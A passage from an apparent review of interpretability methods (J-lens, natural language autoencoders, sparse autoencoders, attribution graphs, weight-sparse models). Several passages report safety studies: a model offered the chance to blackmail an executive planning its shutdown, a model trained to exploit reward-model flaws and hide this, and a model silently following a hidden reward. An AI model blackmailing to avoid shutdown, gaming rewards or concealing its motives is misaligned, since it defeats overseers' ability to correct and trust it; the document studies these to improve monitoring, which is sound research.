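For monitoring, this means that finding something in the J-space is much more informative than finding nothing. In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and has an opportunity to blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down. The J-lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. Removing the directions for such words increased blackmail attempts from none in 180 runs to 13 in 180, so the readout had uncovered something that affected the model's behaviour. But Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour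 that training had made routine enough might bypass the J-space, as line breaking does, and then the J-lens would show nothing unusual.

The paper lists several other limits. The lens doesn't show how concepts relate, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" appear as three separate items. Some lists make no sense, and it is unclear whether those are noise or real content. Nobody has worked out what causes a concept to enter the J-space, and nobody can reliably predict which tasks will need it. The boundary near layer 92 is also a judgement based on the data, because the paper offers no principled definition of where intermediate concepts end and output preparation begins.

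All of these experiments used Claude models, whose weights are not public. Anthropic has released code for the J-lens, and the website Neuronpedia shows its readouts for open models. Outsiders could therefore repeat the swaps and deletions on open models, which would be a stronger check than looking at the readouts.

### Concepts longer than one token

The J-lens has one vector per token, so it shows "blackmail" only as "black" and "photosynthesis" only as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues also built a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words to get around this. For each word, Claude wrote short passages that stopped just before the word would naturally come next. The researchers averaged the model's states at those points and computed a direction for the word from that average.

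The template lens found both "blackmail" and "photosynthesis". It also allowed swaps that the J-lens can't make. The model answered "Russian" when asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, and swapping Tchaikovsky for Beethoven changed the answer to "German". However, the template lens sometimes skips to the answer in early layers, as the tuned lens does. Both learn from states that come just before a word rather than from the effect of changing a state, which would explain this.

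Phrases are harder to read from a state than single words because nobody can list every phrase in advance. Several methods therefore let a language model choose the wording. Barez and colleagues describe Patchscopes, which replaces the question mark in a prompt such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?" with a state and lets the model continue. The model never saw such inputs in training, which can distort the result. Another method, LatentQA, trains a model to answer questions about states, but researchers need to know the right answers for its training examples.

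### Describing a state in sentences

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a way to train such a model without knowing any right answers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, each built from a copy of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a state and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor estimates the state from the description alone. If the estimate is close to the original state, the description must have carried much of the state's information.

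They measure success by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h is the original state, ĥ is the rebuilt one, and h̄ is the average state over many texts. For example, if always guessing h̄ gives an average error of 0.5 and rebuilding from descriptions gives 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

The verbalizer and reconstructor first learn from text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which already gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that the reconstructor can use, while the reconstructor learns to use them better. The final FVE was between 0.6 and 0.8. This isn't directly comparable to the J-space's share of variance, because the reconstructor is a large language model that can fill in a great deal from a few hints, whereas the J-space component is a plain sum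 of vectors. A sentence such as "this text is about Korean history" might make the rebuilt state much more accurate without revealing anything about what the model is computing.

The reward does not require the descriptions to be readable. In some early runs without the summary stage, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked whether the two parts were passing information in a hidden code. They paraphrased the descriptions, translated them into French and changed the order of their points. The FVE fell only slightly each time, but it would have fallen much further if the parts had relied on a code that depended on exact wording.

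### Editing the description to change the model

Researchers can also test a description by editing it. When asked to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 normally ended it with "rabbit". The NLA's description of the state at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. In this description, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They rebuilt a state from the original description and another from the edited one, then added the difference to the model's own state. The model then wrote lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

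This worked only about half the time, and some of the results were odd. Adding anything related to mice might also make "mouse" more likely, whether or not the description captured a plan. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt said even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one, without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the difference, the model became much more likely to give an odd number, though the edit added no number to the description.

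The descriptions also helped explain why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model switched, and before any obvious clue in the text. This suggested that the model had learned to look for signs of a user's "real" language. The researchers searched the training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

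Another test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the systems that score its answers, and to hide this. AI agents investigating the model could identify the cause of its behavior with an NLA, even without access to its training data. Sparse autoencoders did not help them reliably. But the choice of layer mattered. When an NLA was trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model, its descriptions included some of the individual flaws but never the scoring system. On a model with the same hidden goal, the J-lens showed "reward" and "bias" at the start of answers to unrelated questions, while the logit lens showed neither.

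### Fluent descriptions can be false

Unlike a lens's list of words, which is obviously incomplete, an NLA's output consists of confident paragraphs that include some invented claims. For example, one description of a text about Korean historical records included the false claim that the text mentioned *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a set of royal annals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more often right than claims about names or quotations. The overall rate of false claims was substantial and hardly changed during training, even as the FVE rose.

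The score can't prevent this, because a false detail can still help the reconstructor. The name of the wrong Korean source points to nearly the right topic, so the rebuilt state ends up closer to the original. When the researchers deleted single claims, removing true ones harmed the reconstruction most on average, but removing false claims related to the text did more harm than removing unrelated ones. The results were too noisy to determine whether any particular claim was true. The researchers therefore look for themes that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, since repeated claims were more likely to be true.

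Those checks work only for claims about the text, because anyone can compare those with the text. Claims about the model's own assessment are harder to verify. In a version of the blackmail test, the NLA's description of Opus 4.6 included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", although the model never wrote anything similar. The verbalizer is a capable language model, and it could have inferred from the subject alone that such a scenario is probably a test. Barez and colleagues report that existing verbalizers often reconstruct the input and draw their own conclusions from it. The first stage of NLA training may add to the problem, because it had Opus 4.5 imagine what a language model would be "thinking about".

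Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to settle this by changing how likely the model was to take a situation for a test. Descriptions mentioned testing more often on safety and ability tests than in ordinary use, and generally less often after the researchers rewrote the prompts to be more realistic. This evidence is limited because a verbalizer that guessed from the prompt's subject would produce the same results. Steering is more convincing because the prompts stayed the same while the researchers pushed the model's states towards or away from "this is a test", and the descriptions changed accordingly. This shows that the NLA responds to that direction in the state, but not that its description of any single state is right.

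NLAs also require a lot of computation. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, and describing each state then takes about 500 tokens. Researchers usually apply NLAs to selected parts of a transcript and check the findings with another method.

For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 and did not mention the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own result. The researchers tested this with an attribution graph, which estimates how a model's features affect one another and the output. The graph showed that features for "ends with 91" were already active while the model was reading the sum, and that these outweighed the tool's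 492 when the model gave its answer.

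## Placing readable units between the ends

A lens can show that "spider" is present in a model's state halfway through answering a question about legs, but not what produced it or how it leads to "8". To follow the computation, a person needs readable units that connect to one another, so that they can trace it in short steps from a token to a feature, from that feature to another, and finally to a logit. Some researchers get such units by training a second network to imitate parts of a finished model, while others train the model itself to have readable units.

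### From sparse autoencoders to cross-layer transcoders

The most widely used tool for finished models is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network with two layers. Its encoder turns a state x into a long list a of feature strengths, and its decoder rebuilds the state by adding up one direction per feature:

a = ReLU(W_enc x + b)

x̂ = W_dec a

Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i a_i. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. The list of activations a_i can be much longer than x, so an SAE can find more features than the state has dimensions.

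The three features stored in a plane are arrows at 120°. If the encoder measures along each arrow and b is zero, a state with only the first feature active gives (1, 0, 0), and the decoder rebuilds the state exactly. A state with the first two features active gives (0.5, 0.5, 0), so the SAE finds the right features but rebuilds the state at half its length.

An SAE describes states, not the steps between them. As Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, put it, the method breaks down what enters and leaves a network's mechanisms rather than the mechanisms themselves. Between the features before an MLP layer and the features after it, there are still thousands of overlapping neurons. A transcoder avoids them by reading the layer's input and predicting its output, so that its features stand in for the neurons. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT)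 extends this to several layers:

| Tool | What it reads | What it reconstructs |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | the state at one point | the same state |
| Transcoder | the input to one MLP layer | that layer's output |
| Cross-layer transcoder | the stream at each layer | all MLP outputs, with each feature writing to its own layer and every later one |

With transcoders, the direct connection between two features is a single number. If feature s has activation a_s and writes the direction d_s, and feature t reads the direction e_t, then s adds a_s (d_s · e_t) to the input of t through the residual stream. The product d_s · e_t depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every text.

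In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained CLTs on an 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in 2024. The largest CLT for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) shorten paths because models often strengthen the same feature over many layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, which the CLT reduced to features in the first layer. The shorter path is easier to read, but it can hide real steps. In the ordinary transcoders, Copenhagen features also activated a Denmark feature, and the two reinforced each other from layer to layer. If the original model does this too, the CLT's graph leaves out that interaction.

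### Drawing an attribution graph

Putting the CLT's features in place of all the MLP neurons gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, it predicted the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. Those prompts excluded cases where the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so this was a fairly hard test. But a model that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct it separately for each prompt:

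1. Run the original model and record its attention patterns, the divisors used in normalization, and the output of every MLP layer.
2. Put the CLT's features in place of the neurons, and add to each layer's output whatever the CLT got wrong on this prompt. These corrections are called error nodes.
3. Hold the recorded attention patterns and divisors fixed.

The corrected model gives exactly the same logits as the original on that prompt. The only remaining nonlinearity is the threshold that decides whether each feature switches on, so a feature's input is a plain sum of contributions from tokens, earlier features and error nodes. An attribution graph draws each contribution as an edge:

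A_s→t = a_s w_s→t

Here a_s is the strength of the source s, and w_s→t adds up all the direct routes from s to t, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads.

Suppose a "say Austin" feature receives 2 from a "Texas" feature, 3 from a "say a capital" feature and −0.5 from an error node. Its total input is 4.5. To compare the sources, the method takes the absolute value of each input and divides it by the sum of the absolute values, 5.5, which gives "Texas" a share of 0.36. If "Dallas" has a share of 0.8 in the input to "Texas", the path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "say Austin" has a strength of 0.8 × 0.36 ≈ 0.29.

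With all these shares in a matrix A, the entries of A² give the total strength of two-step paths, those of A³ the strength of three-step paths, and so on. The sum has a short form:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

A node's influence on the answer is its entry in B for the output logit. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers delete the nodes and edges with little influence. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes but reduces the explained share of the behaviour by only 20%. Hundreds of nodes can remain, and the researchers manually group those that play the same part into "supernodes".

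### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" as its introductory example. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". It might first infer that Dallas is in Texas, or it might have memorised a direct link between the two cities.

The graph contains both two-step reasoning and a shortcut. In the two-step route, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate "say a capital" features. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features then activate "say Austin" features, which raise the logit of "Austin". The shortcut consists of direct positive edges from "Dallas" to "Austin".

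All this describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening in the original. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly changed "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but not "Texas". When they suppressed "say a capital", the model continued with something other than a capital.

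For a more specific test, the researchers built a second graph from the same question about Oakland and found its "California" features. On the Dallas prompt, they then suppressed "Texas" and activated "California", and the model answered "Sacramento". A pure shortcut from Dallas to Austin wouldn't produce that answer. Swapping in places that aren't US states sometimes required a stronger intervention, perhaps because their features fit less naturally into this circuit.

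The example is cleaner than most. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. Even in those cases, the graphs explain only a small part of what the model does. When a graph does work, an experienced person can often find the main mechanism in under ten minutes and work out the overall picture in an hour or two. Anthropic released tools for drawing these graphs for open models in May 2025.

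Ameisen and colleagues also drew a graph for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the kind of question Google DeepMind's team had failed to reverse engineer. One path runs from Michael Jordan features to basketball features, and another from "plays" and "sport" to features for naming any sport. But the part around the name is still messy. One feature in the first layer already responds to the pair "Michael Jordan", while others respond to several celebrities or to unrelated words such as "synergy". So the graph has readable units between the athlete and the sport, but it doesn't reduce the lookup to a simple procedure.

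### Labelling features from both sides

The label "Texas" isn't in the weights, so people have to choose it or have a language model choose it. As in the rest of the strategy, they rely on inputs and outputs. For the input side, they collect the texts that activate a feature most strongly and look for what these have in common. For the output side, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tried two methods in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. One applies the final normalization and the unembedding to the feature's direction, which amounts to a logit lens for a single feature. The other amplifies the feature while the model processes random texts and records which tokens' logits change most.

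A feature's inputs and outputs can suggest different meanings because the inputs show when the feature is active and the outputs show its effect. One feature was active on sentences about competition in business and finance, and it promoted words about war. Neither fact alone describes the feature well, but together they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested feature labels against both inputs and outputs in four language models. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to its label and five that should not. The label passed if the first group activated the feature more on average. For the output test, the researchers amplified the feature and two random ones, and a judge had to pick which of the three sets of generated text fitted the label. Labels based on activating texts usually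 did better than output-based labels on the input test and worse on the output test, with gaps of up to 15–30 percentage points. Combining both kinds of evidence generally worked best. The input test is lenient because the label "animals" could pass for a feature that responds only to horses.

Labels from the unembedding are poor in early layers and gradually improve with depth, which makes sense because an early feature affects the output mostly through later layers. But an early feature usually has a clear input, such as a single token that activates it. A late feature may have less obvious inputs, but it directly promotes particular words. Ameisen and colleagues found these two kinds of features easiest to label. A feature in the middle can be harder to label because the texts that activate it share something abstract and its direct effect on the logits is weak or hard to read.

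Researchers can look at a feature's neighbours in the graph for clues to what it represents. A feature that receives input from "Dallas" and "Houston" and activates "say Austin" probably has something to do with Texas. This inference depends on the neighbours' labels, so one wrong label can lead to another.

Addition shows how easily labelling goes wrong. For "36+59=", Haiku uses separate paths for the last digit and for the rough size of the answer. One feature on the last-digit path responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Ameisen and colleagues had looked only at ordinary text and thought the feature responded to any sum ending in 5. They found the mistake when they ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, because other sums ending in 5, such as 7 + 8, didn't activate it. Nobody can list every possible input for a feature about refusing requests, so similar mistakes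 there could easily go unnoticed.

Output methods can help find inputs that activate "dead" features, which seem never to activate. In some of the Gemma 2 SAEs that Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied, up to 29% of features were dead. Prompts built from the words that such features promote or suppress activated 62% of the dead features in the residual stream, but only 9% of those in MLP layers. Both output methods return vocabulary tokens, so, like the lenses, they work poorly for features that words don't naturally express. Natural language autoencoders can write whole sentences instead, but those sentences may contain false claims, as described above.

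### Which features does training find?

If SAEs uncovered a model's basic units, two SAEs trained on the same states should find the same features. But SAEs trained with different random seeds can find different features, which Barez and colleagues list among the method's known failures. The features also depend on the training data. Sharkey and colleagues describe a case in which SAEs trained on general web text had no good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chats did.

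Choosing data that resembles the behaviour under study helps with the second problem. Neither problem undermines the intervention results, because the original model's output changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento" regardless of which features another training run would have found. But the instability is a reason not to treat any one dictionary as the definitive list of a model's features.

The features can also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The CLT had split "say 'during'" into features for different contexts, and larger CLTs split it further. In a related problem called absorption, a specific feature takes over some of the cases that a general one should cover. The general feature might then become "US cities except New York and Los Angeles", which is an odd thing for a network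 to represent.

Researchers usually work around feature splitting by grouping related features into a supernode. In an acronym prompt, for example, the three features for "Digital" respond to different contexts, but all of them matter only because the word starts with D, so the researchers treat them as one. This grouping is slow, subjective and specific to each prompt. Ameisen and colleagues think a more systematic method, the Matryoshka SAE, may help. It nests small dictionaries inside larger ones so that general features can exist alongside specific ones. Sharkey and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether splitting is a problem at all, and for some purposes it may not be, since a narrow feature can still be accurate.

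SAEs can also produce too many feature activations to read. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that the company finds SAEs valuable for examining safety-related behaviour, but that a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of activations, many of them about syntax or word choice. Anthropic's researchers tried averaging the residual stream over a whole turn of conversation and training an SAE on the averages. One test asked a Qwen model for the highest number below 100 without a 9, and the model answered 95. The strongest features of an ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE had a feature for wrong answers to number puzzles.

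A judge model chose the turn-averaged features as the better description of the turn 77% of the time. They were less accurate for identifying the right turn out of ten (74% against 95%), because averaging loses specific words. Averaging suits an auditor looking for a pattern of behaviour, but it discards the token-by-token detail that a reverse engineer needs.

### What a graph leaves out

Error nodes make the corrected replacement model match the original model, but they don't explain how it works. They feed into other nodes but have no inputs of their own, and they can't be labelled. In one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues disguised a request for malware with scrambled capitals and spelling. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the model's refusal came from.

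The missing part can be large. Sharkey and colleagues describe an SAE with 16 million features that, when inserted into GPT-4, reduced GPT-4's performance to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computation. Larger dictionaries reduce the error, but they need more computation and split features further. An extreme one would have a separate feature for every example. Using a CLT instead of ordinary transcoders helps without adding features. On one prompt, it raised the share of influence on the answer that could be traced back to input tokens rather than error nodes from 37% to 61%.

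Graphs also omit features that are off, even when their being off explains the model's behavior. In Haiku, features for "can't answer" are on by default when a user asks a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher has to notice that the "can't answer" features are off. Lindsey and colleagues found these features by comparing his name with an invented one, "Michael Batkin". This method works if the researcher already suspects which comparison to make.

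A more basic gap is that the graphs don't explain attention patterns. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph correctly connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the answer, but it omits the main step, in which an induction head attends to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it. That step is missing because the attention pattern is frozen. On multiple-choice questions, the graph likewise shows the model copying the letter B but not how it identified B as the right answer. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" for behaviour of this kind.

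They suggested a fix that follows from the algebra of attention. The score between two positions depends on a product of the states there, so if each state is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs:

score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (d_i^T W_QK d_j)

The strengths of the features at the two positions are a_i and b_j, and their directions are d_i and d_j. In the "Aunt Sally" example, the pair that matters should be "this token is Aunt" and "the previous token was Aunt". But with 235 active features at each position, one score has about 55,000 pairs. Kamath and colleagues used this method later in 2025. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) credit them with progress but note that the result is usually not a simple circuit, because the computation is spread over many heads. The weight decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues found pieces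 spanning several heads, so it may suit this part of the problem better.

### Connections that hold for every prompt

Each attribution graph describes one prompt. To understand a model more generally, one would want the fixed connections between features, d_s · e_t, but there are too many of them and most are misleading. With millions of features sharing one stream, even features that are never active together can have a large connection by chance. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a "say a game name" feature, many were to features unrelated to games.

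They filtered these out by multiplying each connection V_st by a measure of how often the two features are active together:

V′_st = V_st · E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

E is the average over many texts. If two features are never active together, the numerator is zero and the connection disappears. Many more of the remaining connections made sense, but the filter also removes real ones. If a feature for "Montreal" always kept a feature for "say English" switched off, the two would never be active together, and the filter would delete the connection that keeps "say English" off.

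Restricting the analysis to one subject works better. Among features active on addition problems, most connections made sense without the filter. For instance, "ends in 5" features received input from features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8.

### Training with most weights at zero

Accidental connections would be less of a problem in a model with far fewer connections. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which made the model less likely to spread a concept over many coordinates.

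They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible next tokens, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still did well when everything outside it was held at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance.

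The circuit for closing strings has only nine connections. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it selects the matching mark. A person can follow every step of this circuit from token to logit without a replacement model or error nodes.

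Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but 0.05 among 40. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way, which suggests that they use a similar method.

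The researchers chose the circuits that looked simplest, and each still took about a day to interpret. They also started from a known task. Someone might have found the string circuit without knowing what to look for, because its four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model. The researchers doubt that anyone could have found the bracket circuit that way, because its components have about 1,500 connections.

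*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines whether people can explain single weights in addition to selected circuits. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models have an explanation that passes two separate checks, far more than in ordinary models. Since the zero weights need no explanation, the explained weights and the zeros together make up a large part of the network.

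Gao and colleagues estimate that a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of the same ability, both to train and to run. Making the weights sparser improves interpretability but reduces ability. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but they had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect the method to produce a leading model.

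Researchers have proposed using sparse models to study ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a four-layer ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' states at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single mark instead of a double one. A second edit, meant to make the model treat "return True" like "while True", had a weaker effect. Training a bridged model only on a narrow subject, such as deception, might take little enough compute to be practical for a large model, but this is still only a proposal.

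### Units built from "and" and "and not"

Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, leaves the number of weights alone and changes what each unit can compute. Each MLP layer first forms two sets of values between 0 and 1:

A = σ(W_a x), B = σ(W_b x)

The function σ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The layer then computes A × B, which is high when both conditions hold, and A × (1 − B), which is high when the first holds without the second. If A is 0.9 and B is 0.8, the products are 0.72 and 0.18. In the attention heads, the same construction replaces the values that the head moves. A unit can still write anything back to the stream.

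A value near 0 or 1 is easier to interpret than one near 0.5, so training includes a penalty on v(1 − v), which is largest at 0.5. On its own, this penalty ruined the model. Its average over many inputs is

E[v(1 − v)] = μ(1 − μ) − var

where μ is the mean of v and var is its variance. A useful detector that is at 1 for half of the inputs and at 0 for the rest has μ = 0.5 and var = 0.25, so its penalty is zero. A value stuck at 1 has μ = 1 and var = 0, and its penalty is also zero. Training favoured the stuck values, and only 2% of those in the MLP layers remained useful. Oskin therefore added a second penalty for any value whose variance falls below 0.003.

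With this fix, and with each unit free to blend in some of an ordinary neuron's behaviour, 78% of the values in the MLP layers and 50% of those in the attention heads were "selective", meaning that they were usually close to 0 or 1 and varied with the input. The model predicted text about as well as an ordinary one of the same size, so it lost far less performance than models with sparse weights. However, a selective unit isn't necessarily one that a person understands, because someone still has to work out what feature of the input its values indicate.

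Oskin tested this by reading the outputs of the MLP units. With the logit lens, 38.7% of the units promoted tokens from a nameable category. Allowing a tuned lens as well raised this to 65.3%, leaving about a third of the units without a clear name. However, a tuned lens can show the model's upcoming answer instead of what a unit represents.

The units without names tended to carry the more abstract content. In one of the late layers, a single unit detected newlines perfectly, while a signal for clause boundaries was spread over 21 units. Oskin also removed the contribution of a layer's "and" units and restored it a few directions at a time. In the first layer, four directions recovered 95% of the effect, but layers 9 and 10 of the 12 needed about 256. The model spreads its abstract concepts over many units even when every unit is a simple logical operation.

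Individual predictions can still become much easier to explain. In a variant trained to keep its units from being active together, the prediction of "than" after "The cat is much bigger" came from about 15 effective contributors, compared with about 1,200 in an ordinary model. The largest were an attention head that attends to "bigger" and MLP units that respond to words such as "longer", "more" and "less". When the next word was less predictable, as after "They will never", the contributions were again spread over hundreds of components.

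Oskin trained each version once, with 125 million weights. Larger models may be harder to make readable, since Elhage and colleagues' SoLU helped much less in their largest model than in the smaller ones.

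## Why matching both ends does not settle the middle

On the Copenhagen prompt, ordinary transcoders gave a seven-step chain, while the cross-layer transcoder traced the same answer to features in the first layer. The two accounts start from the same tokens and end at the same logits but differ in between. This is an example of underdetermination, in which the evidence fits several explanations. Neural networks are prone to it because many internal mechanisms can turn the same inputs into the same outputs.

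### Two procedures for one function

The function XOR takes two bits, a and b, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A network with two ReLU neurons can compute it in at least two ways:

- Network 1: h₁ = ReLU(a + b), h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1), output = h₁ − 2h₂
- Network 2: h₁ = ReLU(a − b), h₂ = ReLU(b − a), output = h₁ + h₂

| a, b | Neurons of network 1 | Neurons of network 2 | Output of both |
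|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Network 1 counts the ones and subtracts 2 if there are two. Network 2 checks whether either bit is larger than the other. Their outputs on these four inputs are identical, but anyone who can see the neurons can tell the networks apart immediately. However, sometimes more than one explanation fits what the neurons do.

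### Counting the explanations of one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to search the possible explanations systematically, which they did in two ways.

In one study, researchers first looked for circuits in a network that computes XOR and then interpreted them, as in the indirect object identification (IOI) study. They ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. For each one, they listed every way of labelling its neurons as logic gates that fitted the neurons' activations. They found about 536 labellings per circuit on average, or more than 45,000 explanations in total.

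They then started from an algorithm and searched for it in the network, as Alex did with MD5. They tested only two algorithms for XOR but found 159 ways to match their intermediate steps to groups of neurons, including some for each algorithm. All 159 passed a strict test, in which the researchers swapped the intermediate values between inputs and checked that the output changed as it would in the algorithm.

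Network 1 shows how a neuron can have more than one valid label. Its first neuron takes the values 0, 1 and 2. The neuron computes OR if any value above 0 counts as "on", and AND if only 2 does. One could also say that the neuron holds a count and that both labels are crude summaries of it. Some of the 45,000 explanations probably come from forcing neurons into yes-or-no labels and from counting overlapping circuits.

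When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because a network that does more tasks has less room for alternatives, but this effect levelled off after four gates. In the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the researchers found 3,209 working circuits.

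All of these networks are tiny compared with a language model, and the problem may be less severe in models that do many things at once. But Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should explain why. In their experiments, preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one.

Whether an explanation needs to be unique depends on its purpose. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but predict the same results. Similarly, someone who only wants to steer a model can use any explanation that works. An auditor has a harder task, because two explanations that make the same predictions for every tested input may make different predictions for a new one.

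### Recovering the weights from the outputs

In *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, Rolnick and Körding (2019) proved that a network's outputs are often enough to work out its weights, which seems to contradict this section's claim.

The output of a ReLU network is made of flat pieces that meet at creases, and each crease marks where some neuron switches on or off. For example, the function 3 ReLU(x − 2) is zero up to x = 2 and then rises with a slope of 3. Someone who only sees the outputs can infer that a neuron switches on at 2 and adds 3 to the slope. They can't tell whether the network computes 3 ReLU(x − 2) or ReLU(3x − 6), but these are the same function. For larger networks, the method works as follows:

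1. Query the network along random lines through the input space and find the points where the slope changes.
2. Pick out the creases that never bend. These belong to neurons in the first layer, and the equation of each crease gives that neuron's weights, up to a scaling factor.
3. Follow the creases that do bend. A later neuron's crease bends where it crosses the crease of an earlier neuron, and the amount of bending gives the weight between the two.

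The method recovers the network up to the order and scaling of its neurons. The proof covers almost all fully connected ReLU networks that meet certain conditions, one of which is that the creases of any two connected neurons cross somewhere. In practice, Rolnick and Körding recovered the first layer of networks with two to four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks.

The two results are compatible because Rolnick and Körding can query a network on any real numbers, which provides much more information than four pairs of bits. At a = b = 0.5, network 1 outputs 1 and network 2 outputs 0, so one extra query distinguishes them. Users of a language model can't make such a query because they can enter only whole tokens.

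Knowing a network's weights is not enough to explain how it works. Méloux and colleagues knew every weight of the networks they studied, and still found thousands of ways to describe what those weights do. Recovering the weights from a network's outputs would only give a researcher what mechanistic interpretability usually starts with.

### Tests that reach into the middle

To narrow down the explanations, researchers change something inside the network and check whether the result matches what an explanation predicts. Wang and colleagues judged the IOI circuit by three criteria:

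- Faithfulness: the circuit alone behaves like the full model.
- Completeness: removing the same components from the circuit and from the full model affects both equally.
- Minimality: every component in the circuit contributes something.

A circuit can be faithful without being complete. Suppose components A and B can each produce the answer alone. A circuit that contains only A will match the model's output. But if a researcher removes A from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails while the model still works by using B.

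These criteria concern which components matter. Causal scrubbing tests hypotheses about what those components represent. As Barez and colleagues describe it, researchers replace an activation with one from another input that should be equivalent under their hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, the model's behaviour should stay the same.

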